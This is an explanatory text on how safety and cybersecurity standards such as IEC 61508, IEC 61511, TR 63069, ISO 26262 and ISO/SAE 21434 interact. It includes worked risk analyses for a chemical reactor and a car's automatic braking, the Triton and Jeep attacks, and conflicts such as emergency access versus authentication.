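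*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* is more critical of the standard. IEC 61511 requires access control but gives no guidance on who should have access. A company might give access to the plant's security guards because it already trusts them with physical security. Guards who patrol in pairs can watch each other, but a guard watching a colleague use a keyboard may not be able to tell what the colleague is doing.

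The chapter also lists weaknesses that the London institute Chatham House found in nuclear power plants in 2015. Operators charged their phones from USB ports in control rooms, factory passwords were left unchanged, and some plants had undocumented internet connections. According to the chapter, the measures in the two standards are not enough to eliminate any of these weaknesses, but it leaves the detailed proof as an exercise for the reader. This seems too harsh on IEC 61511. A competent assessment would find a factory password on the trip, and clause 11.2.12 would then require the company to deal with it. The undocumented connection is better support for the chapter's claim, because assessors could miss it and the design has to withstand only the risks they have identified.

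### The attack on a safety system in 2017

The year after the new edition of IEC 61511 appeared, attackers used malware called Triton against a safety instrumented system at a plant in the Middle East. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) seems to mean this attack when it mentions the first reported cyber-attack on such a system. By the commonly reported account, the attackers reached the engineering workstation staff used to program the safety controllers and tried to load their own code into the controllers. Some of the controllers detected an inconsistency and went to their safe state, which shut down the plant and led the owner to investigate.

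The plant had a safety system separate from its ordinary control system, as good practice recommends. Separate controllers protect against a shared hardware fault, and engineers had tended to assume that intruders could not reach the safety controllers either. However, the workstation provided a route to them, and the reactor has the same weakness in its maintenance laptop. The shutdown is only limited reassurance, because the controllers reacted to an apparent mistake in the attack. More careful attackers might have disabled the protection and left the plant running. StJohn-Green and Wetherill conclude that safety systems need security measures because an attack can otherwise invalidate the argument that the plant is safe. They also consider existing safety analysis inadequate for the risks of networked digital equipment.

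### The security environment in TR 63069

As a technical report, TR 63069 makes recommendations and leaves the requirements to IEC 61508 and IEC 62443. Its central concept is the "security environment". Shortly before publication, the text described this as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective" (quoted in Ladkin, 2019, *IEC TR 63069*). The report explains this as all the countermeasures that the safety functions need to operate under protection, including measures at the perimeter, on the units inside, and for the interaction between those units.

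At the reactor, the security environment would include the firewall between the office network and the control computer, the rules for using the laptop, and the passwords on the trip. It could also include measures unrelated to safety, such as protection for the recipe. According to a note, a security environment differs from a zone in IEC 62443 because it is supposed to be a collection of measures rather than equipment. Ladkin, who taught at Bielefeld University and has followed the report for years, finds even this muddled because a collection of measures has no perimeter.

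He summarizes the recommended procedure in four steps. First, security specialists assess the security risks and choose measures against them. Second, these measures together form the security environment. Third, safety engineers carry out their hazard and risk analysis, assuming that security is assured. Fourth, the rest of the development follows from that analysis as usual.

Safety work and security work therefore stay separate but exchange results. Hunter (2019), in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, writes that integrating safety and security risk management would be good but is not practical, and that this is the reason for the IEC report's scheme of interactions. Hunter belonged to the working group that wrote the report, but he gives his own views. The report makes recommendations for each life-cycle stage and also places both risk assessments within a broader,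 higher-level one, where the company can weigh safety and security measures against each other.

The report also treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as a safety matter and the prevention of malevolent and unauthorised actions as a security matter. An operator who habitually silences an alarm because the noise bothers him would come under safety, and an intruder who silences it would come under security. An operator who disconnects the alarm between inspections is harder to place. The security team may not regard him as a threat, because he means the plant no harm, but he adapts his behaviour to the inspections, which safety engineers do not expect of ordinary misuse.

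The report also has three guiding principles. Guiding principle 2 is that safety equipment should not weaken the security measures. Hunter reads it as covering features such as an emergency password that lets operators into a safety system quickly but would also let in an attacker. Guiding principle 3 is that safety and security measures should be compatible, so that, for example, an expired security certificate does not lock staff out of a safety system in an emergency. Guiding principle 1, the controversial one, is that security measures should protect the safety functions and that "Evaluations of safety functions should be based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures."

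### How far safety engineers can rely on the assumption

Taken literally, guiding principle 1 allows safety engineers to assume throughout their evaluation that every relevant countermeasure works, and it contains no instruction for when one fails. The report is only advisory, so a company may ignore the principle, but if a company follows it, the resulting SIL applies only to a trip that no one has attacked.

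Such an assumption is hard to avoid. Hunter cites another engineer, David Mentré, who asked how anyone could design a safe railway interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements) without it. If attackers can overwrite the interlocking's software, they can make it do anything, including send two trains towards each other. Likewise, if the reactor's safety engineer has to allow for an arbitrary program in the trip, calculations of λ, T and β are meaningless. Hunter understands the principle as an instruction to the two professions to work together until the security specialists have minimised the risk to the safety system, after which the safety engineers can proceed. He concedes that the committee could have phrased the second sentence better.

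Ladkin's main objection is that the assumption is reasonable only if somebody has tried to establish that it is true, and he finds nothing in the report to suggest that anyone must evaluate the security assessment for completeness. Thomas (2019), replying to Ladkin on the same mailing list in *IEC TR 63069*, makes the related point that an environment that *ensures* protection has, by definition, no vulnerabilities that could affect safety. Such an environment is desirable, but the definition does not help anyone build one or prove that they have one. Both later took their criticism to a conference on safety-critical systems, where Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, called the concept overly strong and Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, called the whole report a misleading guide.

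The British standards body, BSI, has since come close to their position. Its 2025 guide to mistaken assumptions, *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity*, includes "I can assume a perfect security boundary". It also warns against assuming that a safety sign-off always includes an adequate security sign-off, or that a system secure enough today will be secure enough tomorrow. The guide nevertheless lists TR 63069 as useful literature.

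Hunter's own reasons for caution suggest what to do if the assumption is false. Nobody knows all the vulnerabilities of a system or the skill of a determined attacker, and new attack methods appear after the assessment. In a fault tree, he notes, an engineer who cannot establish the probability that an element fails should set it to 1 and rely on other elements. An intruder who controls both the control computer and the trip can stop the cooling, show the operator normal temperatures and keep the trip from acting. Only the relief valve remains, and it fails on one occasion in a hundred. The company tolerates one burst in a million years, so it could tolerate such an attack at most once in

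1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 years,

and even that would leave nothing for accidents. No security assessment could support a figure like this. The company would do better to improve the relief valve or add another protection without software, because an intruder cannot reprogram a spring.

Ladkin offers a more modest way to write the assumption. The European telecommunications standards body ETSI also defines a security environment, but as a description of the assumptions, assets, threats and possible attackers. A safety engineer reading this can see, for example, that it covers an infected laptop but not a corrupt supplier. Security specialists can also try to show that their measures suffice against the listed threats, which they cannot do for an unspecified set of "relevant" ones. This seems clearly better than the definition in TR 63069, because it keeps the assumption that Hunter and Mentré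 need but makes it specific enough for someone to notice when it stops being true.

The OPC Foundation, an industry group that publishes standards for exchanging data between machines, has a specification for safety-related messages that contains no security requirements. The specification's compliance tests leave security out on the assumption that the underlying communication methods are already secure enough. However, it requires a threat and risk analysis of the finished application under IEC 62443. The maker of a component can therefore start by assuming that the communication is secure, but whoever assembles the plant has to check that it is.

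### The third edition of IEC 61508

While TR 63069 was in preparation, the IEC 61508 committee was discussing how to handle security in the next edition. *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) describes two rival proposals. Ladkin's own proposal changed "should" to "shall" in two places, making it compulsory to analyze security vulnerabilities at the hazard analysis stage. It also required security requirements to address the vulnerabilities found, and the finished system to meet those requirements. He called this minimal because it left the methods to other standards. The other proposal explicitly excluded security analysis from IEC 61508.

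The draft of Part 1 that the IEC circulated for voting in 2025 falls between the two. It requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, for all relevant phases of the life cycle. According to the committee's list of changes, the draft limits its security requirements to that analysis and otherwise refers to external guidance. It does not cover the precautions that may be needed to keep unauthorised people from harming the safety functions. The reactor's engineers would still have to consider what happens if an intruder closes the cooling valve, but they would look to IEC 62443 for ways to keep the intruder out.

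A stronger sentence in the scope of the 2025 draft made it "essential" to take measures in all relevant phases so that the plant achieves functional safety if an assessment identifies a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk. The IEC's later summary of the 2026 text omits this sentence but keeps a reference to TR 63069 for coordinating safety and security, so users of the third edition will reach the disputed principle through a note. The revision also clarifies how far the standard applies to artificial intelligence.

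According to the IEC's project record, the third edition is still in development, and the final vote on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026. The IEC registered the final draft of Part 3, which covers software, on 1 June 2026. The conditional clauses of 2010 remain current until the new edition is published.

### From advice to requirements

The IEC has already tried once to write joint requirements, in *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), a provisional specification for industrial automation and control systems. It covered how to coordinate management, handle changes, carry out hazard analysis alongside threat assessment, and resolve conflicts. The IEC withdrew it in January 2025. A project to turn TR 63069 into a technical specification began in April 2025. According to *Framework for safety and security*, the project entry from the German standards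 body DIN, the new document will specify requirements as well as recommendations on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 to a particular system. If guiding principle 1 became a requirement in its present wording, Ladkin's objection would carry more weight, because a company could cite conformity as a reason not to check the assumption. TR 63069 remains current for now, and its European version passed a review in February 2026 without revision.

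In European law, the Cyber Resilience Act addresses the problem through manufacturers. It applies to most products with digital elements on the EU market, which would include the trip's computer and its programming software. Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, design it accordingly, and deal with vulnerabilities while they support it. *The CRA Timeline* (2026), a chart from exida, a company that certifies industrial equipment, gives 11 September 2026 as the start of the duty to report vulnerabilities and 11 December 2027 as the start of full enforcement. The Act complements IEC 61511 where that standard is weak, because a plant owner can assess how the laptop connects to the trip but can seldom correct a flaw in the trip's own software.

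The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive, connects security to safety more directly. It requires protection against "corruption", meaning that connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazardous situation. The regulation would apply, for example, to a packaged cooling pump with its own controller. The current edition of the IEC's machinery guidance, *Safety of machinery*, also uses the term "corruption" and has sections on portable devices, remote access and direct physical connection. An annex covers events that should trigger a new security risk assessment, which would help when an assumption that was true at start-up no longer holds.

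Manufacturers will probably want to use IEC 62443 to show that they comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. exida expects a second edition of the parts on product development and components, and a European version harmonised with the Act, between late 2026 and early 2028. Enforcement begins before the end of that period, so some manufacturers may have to demonstrate compliance before all the revised standards are available.

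## Road vehicles: ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434

ISO 26262 covers functional safety and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, each with its own risk analysis. ISO 26262 uses a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) for malfunctions, while ISO/SAE 21434 uses a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for attacks.

Cars differ from the reactor in two ways that matter for combining the analyses. Unlike the reactor, whose trip can always shut the feed, a car has no action that is safe in every situation, since full braking can prevent one collision and cause another. Manufacturers also install the same software in many cars, so an attacker who finds one weakness may be able to exploit it in all of them.

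### From the Jeep attack to UN Regulation 155

A demonstration in 2015 showed that attackers no longer had to be physically close to a car to interfere with it. Reportedly, two security researchers took control of a Jeep through its mobile-network connection while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled the affected models to correct their software. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) cites the attack as proof that an intruder can remotely control almost any vehicle function, including the brakes, if the car lacks suitable countermeasures.

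The engineering association SAE International published a cybersecurity guidebook, SAE J3061, in January 2016, according to a timeline by the security consultancy NCC Group (2025). ISO and SAE then jointly wrote a full standard. Its final draft, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), replaced J3061 and completely reworked its contents. The standard appeared on 31 August 2021 (SAE International, *Road Vehicles*, 2021). It does not prescribe any particular technology and applies only to systems whose development or modification began after publication.

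UN Regulation 155 gave carmakers a legal reason to do this work. WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, adopted it in June 2020, together with a regulation on software updates. Where Regulation 155 applies, a manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system to get approval for a new type of vehicle. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) points out that the UN regulations are binding, unlike the two standards.

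### Braking because of a fault

Some cars brake automatically when a camera detects an obstacle. The camera's computer sends a braking message over the car's internal network, and the brake controller applies the brakes. If a fault makes the computer send this message when the road is clear, the car still brakes fully.

In a HARA, engineers combine a malfunction like this with driving situations to get hazardous events, and rate each event on three scales. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* lists the classes on each scale. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

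The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The levels for S3 events are as follows.

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

QM means that ordinary quality management is enough. The result is one level lower for S2 and two levels lower for S1. An event rated S0, E0 or C0 needs no ASIL.

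None of the scales measures how often the camera's computer fails, because an ASIL, like a required SIL, is a target for preventing such failures. Exposure plays roughly the same role here as the frequency of cooling loss did in the reactor's risk analysis.

If a malfunction makes the car brake fully on a busy motorway and the driver behind cannot stop in time, the collision could kill someone (S3). People often drive in such traffic (E4), and neither driver can do much to prevent the collision (C3), so the event is rated ASIL D. At walking pace in a car park, the same malfunction would injure nobody and need no ASIL. These ratings are illustrative, and two manufacturers could disagree about them. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) provides a method and example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion, but covers only collision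 hazards.

The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake fully without an obstacle", which takes the highest ASIL among the hazardous events it covers. They also estimate the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before causing the hazardous event. If full braking slows the car by 9 metres per second every second, a false command that lasts 0.2 seconds slows it by 1.8 metres per second, or about 6.5 km/h. The driver behind might cope with that but not with a command that lasts three seconds, so another part of the car would have to detect and cancel a false command within a fraction of a second. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on real industrial HARAs, includes tasks on ratings, safety goals and fault-tolerant time intervals.

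To meet the goal, the engineers might require a radar to confirm the obstacle before the car brakes fully. They might also give each message a checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents that the brake controller can use to detect accidental corruption.

### Braking because of a forged message

A TARA starts from assets, which are objects that have value and cybersecurity properties such as integrity or availability. Here the asset is the braking message and the property is its integrity. The damage scenario is that the car brakes fully on the motorway and the car behind hits it. The threat scenario, which is the potential cause of the damage, is that an attacker forges the message.

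The team next rates the impact of the damage scenario in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) as severe, major, moderate or negligible. It must derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, so an S3 collision is severe. The collision's operational impact might be major, because the car needs repairs, and its privacy impact negligible. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a damage scenario by its effect on road users, who include the vehicle's owner but not its manufacturer. The cost of a recall like the Jeep's would therefore not count, although companies may add their own categories.

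The team then looks for attack paths, the sets of deliberate actions that could carry out the threat. Dantas and colleagues analyze a headlamp system from an annex of the draft standard. The attacker breaks into the navigation computer over the mobile network and uses it to send forged messages to a gateway, which passes them to the network that the headlamp controller uses. A very similar path would work for the brakes.

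Attack feasibility is the ease of carrying out an attack path, rated high, medium, low or very low. The draft standard suggests three methods for rating it. The first uses a general scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and the second mainly considers where the attacker has to be. The third, attack potential, combines the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, equipment and window of opportunity that the attacker needs.

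Dantas and colleagues rate feasibility by attack potential, taking the most demanding value for each factor across the attack's steps. With their sample figures, the headlamp attack needs an expert, 14 days, restricted information and standard equipment, and the window of opportunity is unlimited, so they rate its feasibility as high. The expert may have to do most of the two weeks' work only once if every car of the model has the same weakness.

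Finally, the team combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, usually with a matrix. The headlamp attack, with major safety impact and high feasibility, rates 4, and the forged braking message, with severe impact and high feasibility, would rate 5. The team can then avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. The manufacturer could avoid the braking risk by removing the connection between the navigation computer and the brakes, or reduce it with a firewall at the gateway. Insurance is one way to share a risk, but it would not protect the people in the car behind.

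The safety engineers' checksum is little help against this attack. BSI's *PAS 11281* (2018), a British code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles, explains that an attacker who knows the algorithm can change both the data and the checksum. The brake controller needs an authentication code made with a secret key. Such a code also detects accidental corruption, and *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) concludes that it makes the checksum unnecessary. If the two teams never compare their designs, the manufacturer may pay for both measures, or install only the checksum and assume it is enough.

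### Cybersecurity assurance levels

The risk value shows which threats need treatment but not how rigorous the engineering work should be. ISO/SAE 21434 covers this in an informative annex on cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs). *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) describes how the team determines a CAL for each cybersecurity goal from the impact and the attack vector, which is the kind of access the attacker needs. The requirements derived from the goal inherit its CAL, and engineers develop each component to the highest CAL among its requirements. A higher CAL calls for broader or deeper work, such as a wider range of tests.

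ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a companion document in preparation, develops the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) further. According to a presentation published by GlobalPlatform (2025), the draft has three levels: Basic, Intermediate and Advanced. The draft uses the CAL to decide how independent the review of certain assessment decisions should be. Wooderson proposes also using it to decide how independent the assessment itself should be, on the model of ISO 26262.

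| Who assesses the work | Functional safety | Cybersecurity (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment required | ASIL A | CAL 1 |
| Assessment recommended, by a different person | ASIL B | – |
| Assessment required, by someone outside the team | ASIL C | CAL 2 |
| Assessment required, by someone independent of the department | ASIL D | CAL 3 |

PAS 8475 also introduces targeted attack feasibility, the feasibility rating that should remain once the security measures are in place. The manufacturer could tell the supplier of the brake controller that the feasibility of forging a message must be very low. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected this part to be informative only. Targeted attack feasibility resembles the target security level in IEC 62443, because both specify how much resistance a customer wants. A CAL is more like systematic capability in IEC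 61508, because it concerns the rigour of the engineering. A supplier could work to a high CAL and still deliver a brake controller that is fairly easy to attack, if the customer asked for weak protection.

### What the two teams have to exchange

ISO 26262 requires companies to consider effective communication channels between functional safety and related disciplines, such as cybersecurity. Ward (2019) notes in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity* that this is one of the standard's requirements for a safety culture. An informative annex, written from the safety engineer's side, lists possible contact points between safety and security in four phases: safety management, concept, development, and the period after production starts. Ward adds that J3061 had more detailed examples of such contacts, which the draft of ISO/SAE 21434 did not yet include.

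In the same exchange, Thomas accepted that a safety standard could simply require engineers to consider security, but complained that developers and assessors would then have to search for an approved way to do it. ISO/SAE 21434, published two years later, partly answers this complaint by providing a recognised method for the security work. The safety impact in a TARA has to follow ISO 26262, so the security team needs some knowledge of the safety ratings. Neither this rule nor the communication channels amount to a joint analysis, since a company could probably satisfy both with regular meetings and a shared table of severity ratings.

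A more useful exchange would include the HARA's hazardous events and any safety mechanisms already planned. Nigam and colleagues argue that safety results help security engineers set priorities, for instance by showing which component's failure would cause an accident on its own. Security engineers can then focus their penetration tests, which are simulated attacks, on that component. They should ignore the safety team's ratings of how often a failure occurs, since these do not reflect how likely an attack is. Security engineers also have to tell the safety team what they find, for example that an intruder can easily set off an airbag.

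According to Nigam and colleagues, companies often bring safety and security together only late in development, when there are fewer ways left to resolve conflicts. For example, if the security team discovers after the network design is fixed that the braking message needs authentication, the brake controller may not have enough computing power to check the message in time.

### How a rare situation lowers the ASIL

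Suppose the manufacturer sells a simpler version of the braking function as a parking aid. The brake controller accepts the braking message only below 15 km/h, so the HARA no longer includes motorway driving. Full braking at such speeds is nearly always harmless. One exception is braking when a car is creeping over a railway level crossing in a queue of traffic and a train is seconds away. If the brakes lock and the driver cannot release them, the event is rated S3 and C3, like the motorway collision. But very few drivers ever get into this situation, so the exposure is E1 and the event is ASIL A instead of D.

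For random faults this is reasonable. Say that a fault locks the brakes once in a million hours of driving, and that the car spends one part in 100,000 of its driving time in this position, which is 36 seconds in every thousand hours. If the fault is unrelated to the car's position, the two coincide about

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹¹ times per hour,

or once in a hundred billion hours of driving.

An attacker does not have to rely on coincidence, because malicious software in the navigation computer can read the car's position and send the forged message only when the car is on the crossing. If the software can also find out when trains are due, for example from a timetable, the factor of 10⁻⁵ largely disappears. The risk then depends on whether somebody carries out such an attack, which the exposure rating does not measure. Guidance from the University of York gives a similar example, in which false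 data makes an automated vehicle apply its emergency brake at a moment that suits the attacker, such as in the middle of a junction.

The motorway hazard can also return. The 15 km/h limit works only if the brake controller has the car's correct speed, which it may receive in another message on the same network. An attacker who forges both messages could make the controller treat a car travelling at 120 km/h as if it were parking. Safety engineers might reasonably dismiss this combination as too improbable to happen by accident, because two independent faults would have to produce matching errors at the same moment. BSI warns that such combinations become credible under attack.

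According to BSI, attacks can also affect the other two ratings. An attacker can increase severity by causing several failures at once, such as sudden acceleration while the brakes are not working, or by affecting a whole fleet. Controllability can get worse if the attacker distracts the driver through the entertainment system or sets off a flood of alarms. BSI concludes that an ASIL based on random failures might be insufficient once engineers consider attacks.

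Exposure makes the HARA's result misleadingly low for functions that are dangerous only in unusual circumstances, such as the parking aid. It does not do this for the full-speed version of automatic braking, because an everyday situation already makes that function ASIL D, the highest level.

### Whether the TARA recovers the lost risk

ISO/SAE 21434 defines risk by attack feasibility and impact and does not include exposure. If the security team includes the level crossing as a damage scenario, its impact is severe no matter how rarely cars are in that position. If attack feasibility is also high, the risk value is 5, the same as for the motorway. In principle, the TARA therefore accounts for the risk that the HARA discounted.

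The headlamp example of Dantas and colleagues shows how much the safety impact rating depends on the assumed situation. They rate the impact as major when an attacker turns the headlamp off during a night drive, but only moderate when an attacker prevents the driver from switching it on, because they assume that this happens in the morning. An attacker could wait until evening. The second threat gets a risk value of 2, partly because of the morning assumption and partly because they rate its feasibility lower. Security analysts should probably assume the worst situation that an attacker could wait for or bring about.

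A team that takes its damage scenarios from the HARA can repeat the HARA's omissions. The safety engineers may have excluded some situations as E0, or recorded only the events that determined the ASIL. The resulting list could leave out hazards that the engineers dismissed as incredible but that BSI considers plausible under attack.

The rarity of the situation can also affect the feasibility rating, because window of opportunity is one of the factors in attack potential. An analyst might reduce the feasibility from high to medium because the attacker has only a few seconds while the car is on the crossing. That would be fair if the attacker had to stand beside the crossing with a transmitter. If the attack uses software already in the car, the relevant window is the time available for breaking in, because the software can then wait for months.

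Even a perfect TARA leads to security measures and does not change the ASIL. An attack on the parking aid could be carried out remotely and have a severe impact, which would presumably put the parking aid at the highest CAL. Under Wooderson's proposal, someone from outside the department would have to assess its cybersecurity, while ISO 26262 would require no functional safety assessment because the function is only ASIL A. The security assessor would check how the brake controller authenticates messages, but might not examine what it does with an authentic message that contains an impossible speed. Less rigorous development makes errors in handling such messages more likely to survive, and an attacker who controls a component with a valid key could exploit them.

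Neither the severity rating in ISO 26262 nor the impact rating in ISO/SAE 21434 increases with the number of cars affected. One fatal collision is enough for the top grade in each, S3 and "severe" respectively. An attack that stopped ten thousand cars at once would get the same grade as an attack on one car. BSI recommends that companies also assess risks to the wider road network and to society.

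One simple correction would be to set exposure to E4 for every hazard that an attacker could trigger at a chosen moment. This resembles Hunter's advice to set an unknown failure probability to 1 in a fault tree. The level crossing would then be rated ASIL D. But so would most life-threatening and uncontrollable hazards in a connected car, and much of the extra work would go into preventing random hardware failures, which doesn't protect against forged messages.

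It seems better to give the security team every S3 and C3 event from the HARA, including those the safety engineers set aside as too rare. Under another useful BSI rule, designers should treat a component without a safety role as safety-related if it can make a safety-related component do something unsafe and they cannot prevent this. The navigation computer would then need an ASIL, unless the manufacturer separated it from the brakes. Researchers have also proposed extending existing safety analysis techniques to cover attacks. *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) mentions two such methods, SAHARA and FMVEA.

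### Revisions and evidence from practice

ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. The draft of Part 8 enters the enquiry stage, when national bodies vote and comment, on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards body. ISO lists the draft of Part 6, on software, at the same stage. The training company Omnex (2026) expects the new edition to be published in the second quarter of 2028, but its timetable may not be reliable because it did not expect enquiry drafts until late 2027. The 2018 edition applies until the new one is published. ISO confirmed the 2018 software part in 2024, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018).

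ISO/SAE 21434 is listed as current but under review in the BSI catalogue entry for *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Its companion documents are behind schedule. In December 2025 Wooderson expected PAS 8475 in the first quarter of 2026, together with ISO/SAE TR 8477, which gives guidance on verifying and validating cybersecurity. However, DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) still lists PAS 8475 as a draft, dated July 2026. A technical specification on auditing cybersecurity management systems, which will replace a 2022 version, is in its approval phase, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*.

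Much less is known about how companies run the two analyses together. The most relevant recent evidence covers only the TARA. Jing and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, who found it labour-intensive because they lacked automated tools. They were also dissatisfied with the available threat catalogues. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which reports these interviews, adds that a TARA usually ends with goals, requirements or design patterns, which the system's builders must turn into working rules at particular points in the network. Small errors at this step could undo a good analysis. For example, the TARA might call for blocking braking commands from the navigation computer, but a technician might configure the gateway to let them through.

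Researchers continue to propose ways to combine the analyses. Piatek (2025) calculates one weighted score from hazards and threats, with weights for different areas of the vehicle. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) uses copulas, functions that link separate probability distributions, to model how the two kinds of risk depend on each other. These proposals do not show what manufacturers do. Czekster reports that organisations are reluctant to share their threat models, mainly for fear of helping attackers or competitors, so outsiders may find it hard to learn more.

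## Where safety and security requirements conflict

When the safety and security teams exchange results, they may find that their requirements conflict. The reactor's security team might want a login on the operator's screen to stop intruders from switching off the alarm, while the safety team wants the operator to be able to cut the feed without delay. A better design removes some of these conflicts, but for the rest, somebody has to decide how much of each requirement to give up.

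### Four relations between the requirements

Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou (2010) distinguished four relations between safety and security requirements, one of which is conflict, or antagonism. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) applies these relations to industrial control systems (ICS).

| Relation | Meaning | Example at the reactor |
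|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One requirement holds only if the other does | The trip's failure probability is valid only if nobody has altered its program |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | A key switch that blocks program changes stops an intruder, and also a technician who has connected to the wrong computer |
| Antagonism | A measure for one harms the other | A login on the feed shut-off keeps intruders out but slows the operator |
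| Independence | Neither affects the other | The spring in the relief valve and the encryption of the recipe |

One measure can appear in several rows. Authentication, for example, protects the trip's program, on which safety depends, but can also delay an emergency action. It therefore makes more sense to assess a measure's effect on each task than to label the measure itself.

Li and Hankin calculate the relations using two scores. Analysts list the conditions that make a plant safe, unsafe, secure or insecure. The safety score is the number of safe conditions the plant currently meets minus the number of unsafe ones, and the security score works the same way. A change has conflicting effects if it raises one score and lowers the other.

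One example is a pipeline with a pump and a valve, each with its own controller. If the pressure is abnormal, the pump has to stop and the valve has to close. Normally the pump's controller sends an alarm to a control centre, which sends commands to both controllers. If an attacker jams this connection, the pump's controller stops the pump by itself and signals the valve's controller directly to close the valve. Engineers then patch a vulnerability in the link between the two controllers, and the patch accidentally blocks the link. The security score rises from −3 to −2 because there is one fewer unpatched connection. The safety score falls from 1 to 0 because the valve no longer closes.

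The scores weight every condition equally, so a patched connection counts as much as a working shutdown, though Li and Hankin plan to add weights. The conflict in this example comes from a faulty patch, since a correct one would have improved security without blocking anything.

Analysts have to keep safety and security requirements separate to find conflicts between them. Li and Hankin cite an argument by Eames and Moffett that merging the requirements into a single consistent list can make conflicts impossible to recognise. For the reactor, such a list might say that "authorised staff can shut the feed promptly", which conceals the conflict over how long authorisation may take. In *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) find only a few methods that specifically identify or resolve conflicts in industrial systems. Several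 others are said to help with conflicts but are not really designed to resolve them.

### Opening or closing on loss of power

Engineers have to decide what each valve and lock does when its power fails. In a reactor, the safety team wants the feed valve to close and the cooling valve to open, and springs can move both valves without power. An intruder then cannot overheat the vessel by cutting the power, but can stop production that way at any time. Batteries ease this conflict by keeping the plant running through short power cuts, and the springs still act when the batteries are empty.

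An electric lock on the control-room door is a harder case. The safety team wants the door to unlock when the power fails, so that people can escape from a fire. The security team wants it to stay locked, so that a burglar cannot open it by cutting the power. A mechanical handle on the inside largely resolves the conflict, because it lets staff leave while the door stays locked from the outside.

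Rescuers are harder to accommodate because, like burglars, they need to get in from outside. Sun and colleagues mention a European luxury car that unlocks its doors if it rolls over, a feature that also makes the car easier to break into. The manufacturer could require several sensors to detect a crash before the doors unlock. A thief would then have to forge more signals, but a damaged sensor could leave the doors locked after a real accident.

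### Emergency access and authentication

IEC 62443-3-3, which covers system requirements, requires control systems to identify and authenticate human users. At security level (SL) 2, each user needs a separate identity. At SL 3, users who connect through an untrusted network also need a second proof of identity, such as a token, and at SL 4 all human users need one.

Sun and colleagues point out that authentication can compromise safety when it delays access to a critical function. At 95 °C, the reactor's operator has a few minutes to cut the feed. The operator could find the screen locked, mistype the password three times, and be locked out for ten minutes. The earlier risk analysis assumed that the operator fails one time in ten. If this lockout made the operator fail every time, bursts would be ten times as frequent.

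Under the standard, authentication must not hinder emergency actions, and operator stations that need an immediate response can be exempt from automatic screen locks and from lockouts after failed logins. Control-room operators may also share a login that identifies their role. With these exceptions, security depends more on the lock on the control-room door, since anyone who gets inside can use the screen.

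A better solution for the reactor is a wired button that needs no login and can only shut off the feed. An intruder who reaches it can stop production but cannot use it to overheat the vessel. Raising the trip limit would still need a login. At SL 4, the system must also be able to require a second person's approval for actions that could seriously affect the process. The company should not apply this approval rule to the button, because the second person may be unavailable when the alarm sounds.

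### The cockpit door

No single action is always safe for an aircraft in flight. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (Karanikas, 2018) cites the locked cockpit door as a case where safety and security can conflict. Airlines fitted reinforced doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out, but cabin crew may need to enter if the pilots lose consciousness.

According to common reports, a keypad outside the door addressed this problem. A crew member could enter an emergency code, and the door would unlock after a delay unless someone in the cockpit refused. This let help reach unconscious pilots, who could not refuse, and let conscious pilots keep out a hijacker who had forced a crew member to reveal the code.

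In March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The cockpit door worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that any attacker would be in the cabin.

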